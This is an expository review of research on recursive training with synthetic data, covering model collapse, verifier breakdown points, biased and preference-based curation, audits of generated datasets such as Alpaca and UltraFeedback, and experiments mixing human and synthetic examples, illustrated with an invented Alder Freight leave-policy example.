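A developer can train a model on generated data, use that model to write the next dataset, and repeat this for many rounds. Whether the models improve or decline depends on what else is in the training data and who checks it. Most proofs on the subject concern models far simpler than language models, often a straight line fitted to data points, because mathematicians can calculate the error of such a model exactly. The accompanying experiments mostly use small models.

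### Training only on the previous model's output

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied the extreme case, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output. They distinguished an early phase of model collapse, in which the model loses rare cases, from a late phase, in which its output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original data.

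The simplest proof concerns a fixed list of possible answers and a model that learns their frequencies perfectly. Each new dataset is a finite sample, so a rare answer can be missing from it by chance. If one in 1,000 examples about Alder Freight mentions the parental-leave exception, and the model writes 1,000 new ones, there is about a 37 percent chance that none mentions it. The exception then cannot return, because it is absent from all later training data. Other answers drop out in the same way until only one remains. An answer's chance of being the last one equals its share of the original data.

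Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of training rounds before a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. They also studied the case where each model fits a bell curve to the previous model's output. Shumailov and colleagues had proved that the curve's spread eventually shrinks to zero, and Suresh and colleagues found that this takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. With 1,000 samples per round, that is about 1,000 rounds, far more than any developer is likely to run, though rare cases can disappear much sooner.

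In a test on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text did worse by 20 to 28 points. When each round also included a random 10 percent of the original text, the decline was minor, but those models also trained for twice as long, so the original text may not be the only reason.

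This theory does not include a reviewer, but a biased one would speed up the loss of rare cases. A reviewer who finds exceptions confusing might reject half of the correct examples that mention one. After one round, the exception's expected share then falls from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, and its chance of being missing from the next 1,000 accepted examples rises from 37 to 61 percent.

### Keeping the original data

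Developers rarely throw away their old data when they generate more. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the data in every round with accumulating them, which means keeping the original data and adding each new synthetic batch. They worked with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The expected error after n rounds is:

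- Replacing: E₁ × n
- Accumulating: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E₁ × π²/6, or about 1.64 × E₁

The first model, trained on real data alone, has an error of E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, d is the number of weights and T is the number of examples added per round. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times E₁ if each new batch replaces the earlier data, and 1.55 times E₁ if the batches accumulate. The tenth batch makes up a tenth of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the weights a tenth as far as it would with replacement and adds a hundredth of E₁ to the squared error.

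More data alone does not produce this result. If the developer discards the real data and trains on ever larger batches of purely synthetic data, the error grows with the logarithm of n, slowly but without limit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Replacing the stories made the models worse each round, while accumulating them left the test error level or slightly lower. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment supports keeping the original data but doesn't show that a person must have written it. In image models trained on faces, the error rose slowly even when the pictures were accumulated, and the models stopped drawing details such as glasses.

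A bounded error can still be larger than the initial error. In the regression formula, every later model is worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) raises this objection to accumulation, citing earlier work in which the large amount of synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

The bound also requires the noise to be random, and a biased reviewer's errors don't cancel out over the rounds. Suppose reviewers shift every synthetic batch by the same amount b away from the model that generated it. In the regression model, after ten rounds this moves the weights by 9b with replacement and by about 1.9b with accumulation (b/2 + b/3 + … + b/10). The shift under accumulation keeps growing, though ever more slowly, so keeping the original data slows the drift from a steady bias but does not stop it.

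### The breakdown point

Feng and colleagues worked out how good a verifier has to be when the training data are entirely synthetic. In their model, a generator sorts examples into two equally common classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier then accepts correct examples at the rate φ and wrong ones at the rate ψ. Correct examples are in the majority among those accepted if

(1 − p)φ > pψ

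which is the same as saying that p is below the breakdown point:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The trained model's predictions match those of the best possible classifier on every test example below p* and on none above it. The failure above p* occurs because most of the training examples have the wrong label.

A reviewer with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.4 has a ratio ψ/φ of about 0.44, which gives a p* of about 0.69. If the generator gets 600 of 1,000 examples wrong, this reviewer keeps 360 correct examples and 240 wrong ones, and the trained model learns the right rule. If the generator gets 750 wrong, the reviewer keeps 225 correct examples and 300 wrong ones, and the model learns the reverse of the rule.

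| Verifier | φ | ψ | Breakdown point p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Bored reviewer who guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Reviewer in the example | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Very strict reviewer | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Perfect verifier | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The very strict reviewer discards 70 percent of the correct examples and still has a higher breakdown point than the reviewer in the example. Only the ratio of the two rates matters here, because discarding correct examples does no harm when data is unlimited. Adding reviewers and combining their votes changes both rates, and therefore p*.

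The sudden switch from entirely right to entirely wrong depends on strong assumptions. There are only two classes, so every wrong label is the opposite of the right one. The data are unlimited, so even a 51 to 49 majority of right or wrong labels determines the outcome. The verifier also judges each example independently, and the simple formula requires the same φ and ψ for both classes.

Real training rarely meets these conditions. A question about a leave deadline has one right answer and many wrong ones, and the wrong ones may not reinforce one another. Answers can also be partly right, and in a finite dataset a narrow majority has only a small effect. When Feng and colleagues simulated finite datasets, accuracy changed gradually. With the weakest verifier they tried, about 10,000 examples produced a better model than a larger number, so more data did not make up for poor checking.

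The assumption of constant rates is most likely to fail when a reviewer is biased. A reviewer at Alder Freight may be careful about most questions but accept "By 31 March" whether or not the question concerns parental leave. On questions where the parental leave exception matters, this reviewer might have φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.95, which gives a p* of 0.49. If the generator omits the exception in 60 percent of its answers to those questions, most of the answers the reviewer accepts will be wrong, and this won't be visible in the reviewer's good average. The rates therefore need to be measured separately for each kind of question, and experiments on real reviewers can help identify where reviewers fail.

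### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on tasks that don't fit the assumptions. In the first, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) calculated the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. A standard program can compute them, so the team could check every answer. They trained the generator on 200,000 solved examples and counted an answer as right if it was within 1 percent of the solution.

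The generator then kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one of the 50 was right in 60.4 percent of cases, but the candidate the generator rated most probable was right in only 19.2 percent. Without any search, the generator's single answer was right in 20.2 percent. The generator often produced a right answer but failed to rank it first, so an outside verifier could greatly improve the selection.

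The team then trained new models on single answers from the generator, using verifiers that accepted all the right answers (φ = 1) and a varying share of the wrong ones. With no checking, even 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times the original amount, produced a model worse than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model matched the generator at a p* of about 0.65.

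That value is below the generator's error rate, which was about 0.80 because the generator was right 20.2 percent of the time. The theory requires the two to be close, and Feng and colleagues describe them that way. With φ = 1, a p* of 0.65 means that the verifier accepted about 54 percent of the wrong answers, so roughly two-thirds of the accepted examples were still wrong when the new model matched the generator. The theoretical threshold probably failed here because eigenvalues, unlike two-class labels, can be wrong in many ways. In this test, p* still ranked the verifiers well, but the exact threshold did not apply.

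The second task was to summarise news articles. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open Meta model from 2023, on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. Various selectors picked the best 12.5, 25 or 50 percent of the model's summaries as training data for a new Llama-2. The team measured quality with Rouge-1, which counts the words a summary shares with the professional one.

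| Who selected the summaries | Result |
|---|---|
| A program that compared them with the professional summaries | Always beat the generator. The best 12.5 percent even beat training on all the professional summaries |
| Llama-2, the generator itself | Beat the generator |
| Llama-3, a stronger summariser | About the same as random selection |
| Random choice | Worse than the generator on the same amount of data, and nearly equal to it with more |

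Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was worse at selecting among Llama-2's summaries. Each model kept the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. Llama-2 tended to select summaries that were easy to learn, while Llama-3's selections were less related to differences in quality among Llama-2's summaries. Llama-2 had also trained on only an eighth of the articles, so the rest were new to it and self-selection did not create information from nothing. The result covers two old models and one scoring method, and a current model judge that reads the article and reasons about each summary could do much better.

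The finding suggests that human reviewers should not be chosen by how well they write. A lawyer who drafts excellent leave policies may still favour generated answers in a lawyer's style over clearer ones that are just as accurate. It is better to have candidates judge a sample of the generator's output, then calculate φ, ψ and p* before spending anything on training.

### A verifier with mistaken beliefs

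Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, examined what happens when the same biased verifier checks the data in every round. They also used linear regression, with θ* for the true weights. The verifier has its own idea of the weights, θ_c, and accepts an answer y to an input x if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here xᵀθ_c is the answer the verifier expects, ‖x‖ is the size of the input, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. A human reviewer doesn't need to know these numbers, because the method uses only a yes or no for each example.

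Suppose Alder Freight takes 15 days on average to deliver a container, but the reviewer believes it takes 17 and accepts any estimate from 14 to 20. The generator's estimates average 12, with a standard deviation of 2. The reviewer rejects most of them, and the accepted ones average about 15, so a model trained on a large number of accepted estimates is almost exactly right after one round. But its new estimates scatter around 15, and the reviewer now rejects more low ones than high ones. The average rises to 16.0 after the second round, then to 16.5 and 16.7, and continues towards 17. The error therefore falls from 3 days to almost zero, then rises towards 2.

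The first theorem explains the early gain. It splits the error after one round into variance, which comes from small or unrepresentative samples, and squared bias. Filtering removes answers far from the verifier's expected answer, which reduces the variance from the first model but adds some of the verifier's bias. The filtered data improve the model if the reduction in variance is larger than the added bias. This is most likely when the first model was trained on very few real examples, because its variance is then large.

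The second theorem covers many rounds of training, each using only accepted synthetic data. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model's weights converge to θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center". Apart from sampling noise, the squared distance to θ_c shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The outcome changes smoothly with the verifier's bias, unlike the sudden switch in Feng and colleagues' theory.

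Stricter review makes the weights converge faster but does not change the values they converge to. Telling a biased reviewer to be stricter therefore brings the model to the reviewer's mistake sooner. Correcting the mistake requires changing what the reviewer believes or adding other information, for example by giving the reviewer the source document, rotating reviewers with different views, or returning to real data.

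Yi and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real pictures and used a second network, the verifier, to select the most realistic 10 percent of its output for each digit. After 40 rounds with a verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better). A generator trained directly on all 60,000 scored 17.56. Without a verifier, the digits deteriorated badly. With verifiers trained on fewer real pictures, quality plateaued early or even declined, as the theory predicts for a biased verifier. The strong verifier had been trained on 120 times as many real pictures as the generator, and the generator improved because the verifier's selections passed on some of that information.

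The team also ran 15 rounds of news summarisation with SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model. In each round, a program kept the one-eighth of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, they fluctuated around the starting point, and the model didn't collapse within the 15 rounds. The experiment supports the predicted early gain, but it doesn't test a mistaken verifier, because the program had human summaries to compare against.

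### Choosing favourites

Many reviewers choose the answer they like best instead of deciding whether each one is acceptable. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analysed this kind of selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). Their example is an image service that shows a user four pictures and keeps the one the user enlarges.

The result assumes that a person picks one of K candidates according to a many-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula, with r(x) as the score of candidate x. The next model trains on the picked candidates. When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of x by exp(r(x)) before rescaling, so t rounds multiply it by exp(t·r(x)). The optimal model in direct preference optimization has the same form, with penalty weight β = 1/t. Ordinary training on the candidates people pick therefore amounts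 to preference training with a penalty that gets weaker every round.

Even a mild preference among reviewers compounds over repeated rounds. If reviewers score short answers 0.2 higher than long ones, and the first model writes equal numbers of each, short answers make up 88 percent of the output after ten rounds. After 50 rounds, they outnumber long answers by about 22,000 to one. At Alder Freight, this would remove nearly all the answers that mention the exception, because those are the long ones.

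Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average score rises towards the highest level the first model could reach, while the variation in scores disappears. Answers that share the top score can all remain, but lower-scoring answers disappear. In an experiment with small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, they selected pictures that a classifier labelled with high confidence, regardless of what the pictures showed. Over ten rounds, some classes still became much more common than others, because the classifier's confidence was higher for those classes. A reviewer who prefers whatever is easiest to recognise can therefore reduce variety, even without favouring any particular subject.

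In the same experiment, mixing in real data kept the ten classes roughly equal, and the average score still rose. The accompanying proof shows that the model can drift only a limited distance from the real data if people's favourites make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of answers they choose from. That means less than half for two answers and less than a quarter for four. Picking the best of many candidates pushes the model more strongly towards the reviewers' taste, so limiting the drift takes more real data.

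The reviewers' preferences may be those of a narrow group. Ferbach and colleagues point to a public collection of rated images whose raters, according to its documentation, came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy backgrounds. Adding reviewers from the same group would make the votes more consistent but would not correct for the preferences they share.

### How strict verification should be

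Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a regression model that learns d weights from n real examples and then generates m answers with random noise of size s₀. An exact verifier accepts every answer within a distance δ of the truth, so a smaller δ means stricter checking. The developer then retrains either all the weights or only k of them. Updating only part of a model is a common way to save money when fine-tuning language models.

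When the developer retrains all the weights and there is enough randomness in the answers, stricter checking lowers the error. When some weights are frozen, the error first falls and then rises again. If the randomness is large compared with the first model's error, and δ is small, the variance that comes from the generated answers is roughly proportional to

(k·s₀/m) × [δ + (d − k)/(nδ)]

The first term in the square brackets shrinks as checking gets stricter. The second grows, because fewer answers pass and the mistakes in the frozen weights have more influence on the fit. The two balance when δ is about √((d − k)/n). With 20 weights, 10 of them frozen, and 2,000 real examples, this value of δ is about 0.07, ignoring constant factors.

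Strict checks also change which questions remain in the dataset. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, its answers pass mainly on questions it could already answer, and training on them teaches it little. Some randomness helps because the model then occasionally gets a question right that it usually gets wrong, and the verifier can keep that answer. Too much randomness increases the error again.

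Sheen and Zhou checked this on real data, using human scores from 0 to 5 for how similar two sentences are. They trained a model on 2,048 scored pairs, generated 32,000 noisy scores for other pairs, and accepted those close enough to the human score. They tried 11 thresholds for the allowed difference, between 0.04 and 3.8, and an intermediate one gave the lowest test error whether they retrained all the weights or half. Noise in the human scores may have contributed to this result. When they held the number of accepted examples constant, a tight threshold did best, so much of the harm from a tight threshold seems to come from leaving too few examples.

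A team with strict human reviewers therefore needs to generate enough examples to make up for the rejections, and to check which questions disappear from the training set. At Alder Freight, a reviewer could reject nearly every answer about parental leave because the generator handles that subject badly. Even if every rejection were right, the trained model would learn nothing about the exception. Writing a few correct answers by hand would help more than relaxing the standard.

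Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended Feng and colleagues' approach to a verifier that checks both whether a label is right and how hard the example is. They proved that when selecting by difficulty alone, with plentiful data and an excellent verifier, it is best to keep the hard examples if the generator is strong and the easy ones if it is weak. In simulations with little data, keeping everything worked best.

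Dohmatob and colleagues use this to explain two results that seem to conflict, both from fine-tuning the same 32-billion-parameter model for AIME, an American school mathematics competition. On the whole 2024 competition, the model scored 56.7 percent after training on 1,000 chosen examples, compared with 53.3 percent after training on the full set of 59,000 they were chosen from. On the hardest questions alone, it scored 28.4 percent with 1,000 examples and 64.9 percent with a million. Their explanation is that the model was already strong on most of the competition but weak on the hardest part. The figures come from separate projects with different datasets, so other differences may have contributed.

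Reviewers have reasons to prefer easy examples, which are quicker to check and safer to approve. This preference may do little harm while the generator is weak. Once the generator has learned the basics, however, the same reviewers would fill the dataset with questions it can already answer and reject those it still needs to learn to answer.

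## Inspections of generated datasets

A developer can use a verifier's breakdown point only if they know roughly how many of the generator's examples are wrong, which requires someone to read a sample of them. Zhang and colleagues report that most evaluations of generated data measure only how well a model performs after training on the data, and that methods for judging the data directly are less developed.

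### Instruction data from 2022 to 2024

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to generate about 52,000 tasks, with inputs and answers, from a pool of 175 tasks written by people. One co-author reviewed a random sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79 percent, and the answer was correct in 58 percent. All three criteria were met in 54 percent. The paper adds that most of the faulty examples were partly correct or at least had the right format. No second person reviewed the sample, so it is unclear how much the results depended on the judgment of this co-author, who had helped build the dataset.

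Stanford's Alpaca dataset was made the same way in 2023 with a newer OpenAI model, and volunteers soon began to correct it. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Alpaca-Cleaned* describes tasks that referred to material on the internet, and the model made up answers to them. Another copy of the card's text on Hugging Face includes an estimate that about 80 percent of the maths problems had wrong answers. No sample size is given, so the estimate is little more than an impression.

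Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *DONKII*, examined the same data more carefully. They took 300 Alpaca examples that were missing from the volunteers' version and paired each with the most similar example in that version. Three team members compared the two without knowing which was which. They recorded 146 errors, counting one only if all three agreed after discussion.

| Fault | Number | Example |
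|---|---|---|
| Stray or repeated text | 77 | An answer that repeats the instruction |
| Task needs an image, a table or the web | 29 | A summary of a newspaper article, given only its web address |
| Wrong fact or arithmetic | 14 | The mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 given as 6.4 instead of 6.8 |
| Answer does not do what the task asks | 13 | Code for calculating an average in place of the average |
| Task lacks necessary information | 13 | Ten fruits to sort into three unnamed categories |

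These 146 errors do not give an error rate for Alpaca, because the sample contained only examples that volunteers had already removed or changed. Even the three expert judges sometimes missed crucial details when reading alone and revised their verdicts during the discussion.

*AlpaGasus* (2023) used a model judge to grade all 52,002 Alpaca examples for accuracy. Only 9,229 (18 percent) reached the threshold of 4.5 out of 5, but an answer can score below 4.5 without being wrong.

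Some inspections do not check whether answers are correct. *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024), which describes a Japanese project, reports that 6 of 100 randomly chosen examples had parts that did not fit together. The developers did not judge whether the answers were true, because they wanted the data to teach a model to follow instructions. The invented public holidays in the Alder Freight example would pass by that standard.

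### The wrong scores in UltraFeedback

In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes software for inspecting data, looked through UltraFeedback, a preference dataset scored by GPT-4. When its staff sorted the winning answers by score, they saw that some with an overall score of 10, the maximum, had highly negative written critiques from GPT-4. They quickly found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem to about 2,000.

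The 2,000 faulty scores affected fewer than 1 percent of the dataset's roughly 256,000 answers. But Zephyr's training pairs used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one, so an answer mistakenly scored 10 was nearly always preferred. If each faulty score belonged to a different prompt, the error would have determined the preferred answer in about 3 percent of the pairs.

Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of GPT-4's four separate ratings instead of waiting for a repair. This changed the winner in about half of the pairs. The 2,000 bad scores can explain only a small part of these changes. Some of the others may come from near-ties, but GPT-4's overall scores and its separate ratings evidently often favoured different answers.

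The 2026 paper *Helpful or Safe?* reports a check in which three scoring models re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose scorers agreed with the marked winner in 73.0 and 74.6 percent of pairs. A scorer trained on safety data agreed in only 45.2 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. The gap suggests that the marks favour helpfulness over safety where the two conflict, so the disagreements should not all be counted as errors. When the answers are about a source document, such as a leave policy, the document settles which one should win. Where no document settles it, reviewers have to agree on what "better" means before they can count wrong marks.

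### Unit tests and online profiles

Code should be easier to check, since a program can run it. In a common type of pipeline, a model writes a solution to a programming problem, along with unit tests, which are short programs that run the solution on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Solutions that pass the tests go into the training set.

In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had programmers examine such tests. The researchers sampled 300 Python problems, 200 with a solution that had passed and 100 with one that had failed. Junior programmers judged the tests and added others for unusual inputs and error handling. Two senior programmers then reviewed and extended their work.

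Excluding 27 cases in which the programmers were unsure, only 21 percent of the generated tests were both correct and complete. Another 53.6 percent were correct but incomplete. For example, correct tests for a program that calculates Alder Freight's leave deadlines would be incomplete if none of them covered an employee on parental leave.

Forty-nine percent of the solutions that had failed the generated tests passed the junior programmers' tests, so the pipeline was probably discarding a lot of good code. Agreement between the generated tests and the experts' tests, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.07, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa between the junior and senior programmers' tests was 0.77. Kappa was only 0.09 even for generated tests that the programmers considered correct, which suggests that their main weakness was missing cases. The generated tests came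 from the simplest of three prompts the team tried, so they do not represent the best a model could write.

*HumanLLM* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.3, a Meta model from 2024, to turn posts, blogs and reviews into profiles of the people who wrote them and question-answer pairs about their behaviour. Early output included profiles with experiences the person had never had, and questions whose answers were already in the accompanying text. A second model scored everything, and filtering cut the question-answer pairs from 2.68 million to 1.28 million.

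Three graduate students who were not among the authors then judged 120 examples from the filtered training set, two students to each example. The average score was 4.65 on a scale where 5 means plausible and free of invented content. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between reviewers, was 0.65.

The average of 4.65 does not give the error rate, since as many as 10 of the 120 examples could have received the lowest possible score if nearly all the others scored 5. The inspection also came after the filter, so it does not measure how often Llama 3.3 invents things before filtering.

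### Answers checked against documents

Checks on document-based answers depend on how much support the reader demands. In *SCORE* (2026), two people and two model judges labelled the same 50 question-answer pairs about hazards. A GPT model matched the human labels 88 percent of the time on the type of hazard but only 45 percent on the timeline, where a Qwen model matched them 40 percent of the time. In one example, the answer gave a vague time that the evidence did not confirm. A lenient reader could accept it because it included a time, but a strict reader would reject it. The answer "Employees must take carried-over leave by spring" would divide reviewers at Alder Freight in the same way, so they need a written rule for such cases before anyone counts errors.

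*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) covers medical claims that models backed with word-for-word quotes. The task is close to checking whether an answer is grounded, although the claims were not training data. Two people labelled 70 claims, and both agreed with the model judge on all 30 that it rated fully supported. Where they disagreed with the judge, they were always more lenient. A filter that kept only the fully supported claims would therefore have wrongly accepted no claims in this sample, but it would have discarded a few good ones.

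Models now also screen older datasets for faults. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to check 21,570 training examples with their reference answers. The model flagged 203, or 0.9 percent (the paper gives 1.9 percent, which does not match its counts). These included 79 questions in DocFinQA, a dataset about financial documents, that could not be answered from the supplied text. The count includes any false alarms and omits any faults GPT-5.4 missed.

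*ListQA* (2026) offers a human-written dataset for comparison. Its questions came from 44 people, and at least three people assessed each one, discarding about 10 percent. A final audit compared 481 answers with the Wikipedia tables they came from and found 8 errors (1.7 percent), most of which were ambiguous questions rather than wrong facts.

### Faults that no single example shows

A reviewer can find each of the faults above by looking at a single example and its source. Other faults are visible only across many examples, each of which may be correct.

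Wang and colleagues noticed one such fault in their generator. When GPT-3 wrote inputs for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. They then had GPT-3 choose the label first and write a sentence to fit it. A set of yes-or-no questions about a leave policy could have the same problem if nearly every answer is yes.

The selection step can also skew a dataset. Gureja and colleagues had a model rate the difficulty of the problems left after requiring different numbers of unit-test passes, and found that stricter requirements removed a disproportionate share of the hard ones. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI found a different problem in UltraFeedback, which contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Argilla had already trained a model on the data, and then warned that the model's TruthfulQA result was probably inaccurate.

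Lost variety is harder to detect, because a reviewer has to know what is missing. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared generated comments with human ones on about 7,500 YouTube videos. They used human comments from 2018 and 2019 to avoid any written by a model. For one video game trailer, a single model repeatedly praised its quality and missed topics that people had raised, including a catchphrase from the game.

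Two of their measures separate repetition from narrow coverage. Dispersion is the average, over pairs of comments, of 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, with negative similarities counted as zero. It falls when comments repeat one another. Coverage starts from clusters of similar human comments:

coverage = (total weight of the clusters that contain at least one generated comment) / (total weight of all clusters)

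Tripto and colleagues increased variety by combining up to about 15 models and giving each a specific angle, such as humour or a technical comparison. The output was still less varied than the human comments, even though the angles in the main experiment came from those comments.

Weighted coverage can be high even when a rare subject is missing. Suppose 97 percent of the questions from Alder Freight's employees concern ordinary leave and 3 percent concern parental leave. With those shares as weights, a generated set with no questions about parental leave still has a coverage of 0.97. It is safer to list the important rules and exceptions in the source documents and count the examples for each.

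### What a random sample can show

The error rate in a sample is only an estimate of the rate in the whole dataset. The audit in *ListQA* comes with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of examples and z is 1.96. If many people each drew a random sample and calculated the interval, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true error rate.

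A reader who finds no errors in a random sample can still calculate an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is q, the chance that n examples contain no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, so a sample of 300 with no errors is still consistent with a true rate of about 1 percent.

| Inspection | Errors found | True rates compatible with the sample |
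|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0 of 300 | Up to 1.0% |
| "Fully supported" verdicts in *Verifiable by Construction* | 0 of 30 | Up to 9.5% |
| *ListQA* | 8 of 481 | 0.8% to 3.2% |
| Format errors in the Japanese data | 6 of 100 | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| Invented example | 20 of 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| Examples with any fault, Wang and colleagues | 92 of 200 | 39.2% to 52.9% |

Once a dataset is much larger than the sample, its size hardly affects the precision of the estimated error rate. A random sample of 200 examples is about as informative for a million pairs as for 10,000. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many examples. With 80 errors in 800 examples, the interval runs from 8.1 to 12.3 percent.

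Reviewers' own mistakes can distort the measured error rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 examples are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 95 percent of the correct examples and 30 percent of the wrong ones. The reviewer will reject 14 wrong examples and 49 correct ones, and report an error rate of 6.3 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. When errors are rare, reviewers should therefore check the rejected examples a second time.

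### Looking for rare faults

Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare faults. Suppose Alder Freight has 50,000 question-answer pairs, and 50 of them wrongly give 31 March as the deadline for employees on parental leave. Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen pairs to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one of these errors.

A search for pairs about carried-over leave might return 400, including all 50 faulty ones. Reading 25 of the 400 at random gives about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one faulty pair. The 12.5 percent error rate applies only to the search results. Multiplying it by their share of the dataset, 400 out of 50,000, gives an overall error rate of 0.1 percent.

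Argilla's sorting worked similarly. A random sample of 100 UltraFeedback answers would have had about a 46 percent chance of containing none of the bad scores, and a reader who found one might not have noticed the pattern. The sample for *Verifiable by Construction* included 10 claims that the judge had labeled unsupported or contradicted, so that the annotators could check those labels too.

Software can suggest which examples to check, but not very reliably. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples by how low a probability a small model assigned to the answers during training. They measured the ranking by average precision, which is higher when faulty examples come first. Their best method scored 55.4 percent, compared with 45.1 percent for a random order. It was good at finding tasks with missing information but almost useless for finding stray text. Someone who knows the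 documents and which mistakes would make an employee lose leave can probably choose better search terms.

### Why faulty data need not mean a worse model

A dataset with many errors can still improve a model. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on their data, including the errors, and its score on 119 unseen tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. The score measures overlap in wording with reference answers. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop when it should have, so even wrong answers could teach it the form of an answer.

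A model that has to learn the contents of a leave policy needs examples with the right dates, because an example with a wrong date teaches it the wrong one. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that errors in the datasets they studied sometimes passed directly into the models trained on them.

Large changes to a dataset can also leave test scores almost unchanged. After Argilla changed the winner in about half of the UltraFeedback pairs, the model it trained scored 7.30 on one chat test and 91.4 percent on another, compared with 7.34 and 90.6 percent for Zephyr. General chat tests may not be sensitive enough to detect what changed. To measure the harm from a missing exception, a developer would have to train two models on data that differ only in that exception, then ask both about parental leave.

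## Training experiments on human data, filtering and hidden traits

Researchers measure how much a fault in the data matters by training models on datasets that differ in one respect and giving every model the same test. Most of these experiments compare synthetic examples with human-written ones, or a strict filter with a lenient one. Hardly any involve people reviewing the generated examples.

### Replacing human examples

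Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, replaced increasing shares of the human-written examples in eight datasets with synthetic ones. In four datasets, the task is to judge whether a text supports a claim, and in the other four, it is to answer a question about a text. GPT-3.5 wrote each substitute, given the same source text as the human example and three samples of human work. Ashok and May kept the training set the same size, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open Meta model, on each mixture, and tested it on human-written examples.

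Replacing up to 90 percent of the human examples usually reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10 percent reduced it a lot. The table gives the results for the question-answering datasets in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Dataset | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
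| FairyTaleQA (children's stories) | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv (emails and discussions) | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES (applying a rule to a new case) | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Ashok and May then compared purely synthetic sets of 5,000 examples with sets that included 125 human ones. They made this comparison three times on each question-answering dataset, and the human examples raised the score all twelve times. The average gain was about 2 points on QAConv, 9 on FairyTaleQA, 10 on ROPES and 19 on CoQA.

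Some of this gain probably comes from the form of the answers. GPT-3.5 wrote longer answers than people did, and BLEU penalises a model that learns to do the same. On CoQA, exact matches fell from 36.2 to 13.6 percent when the last human examples were removed. The paper also reports how often the model's answer contains the reference answer, and the reverse. One of these scores fell from 50.2 to 26.0 percent, while the other stayed at 58.2. This would be expected if the model still gave the right answer but added words around it.

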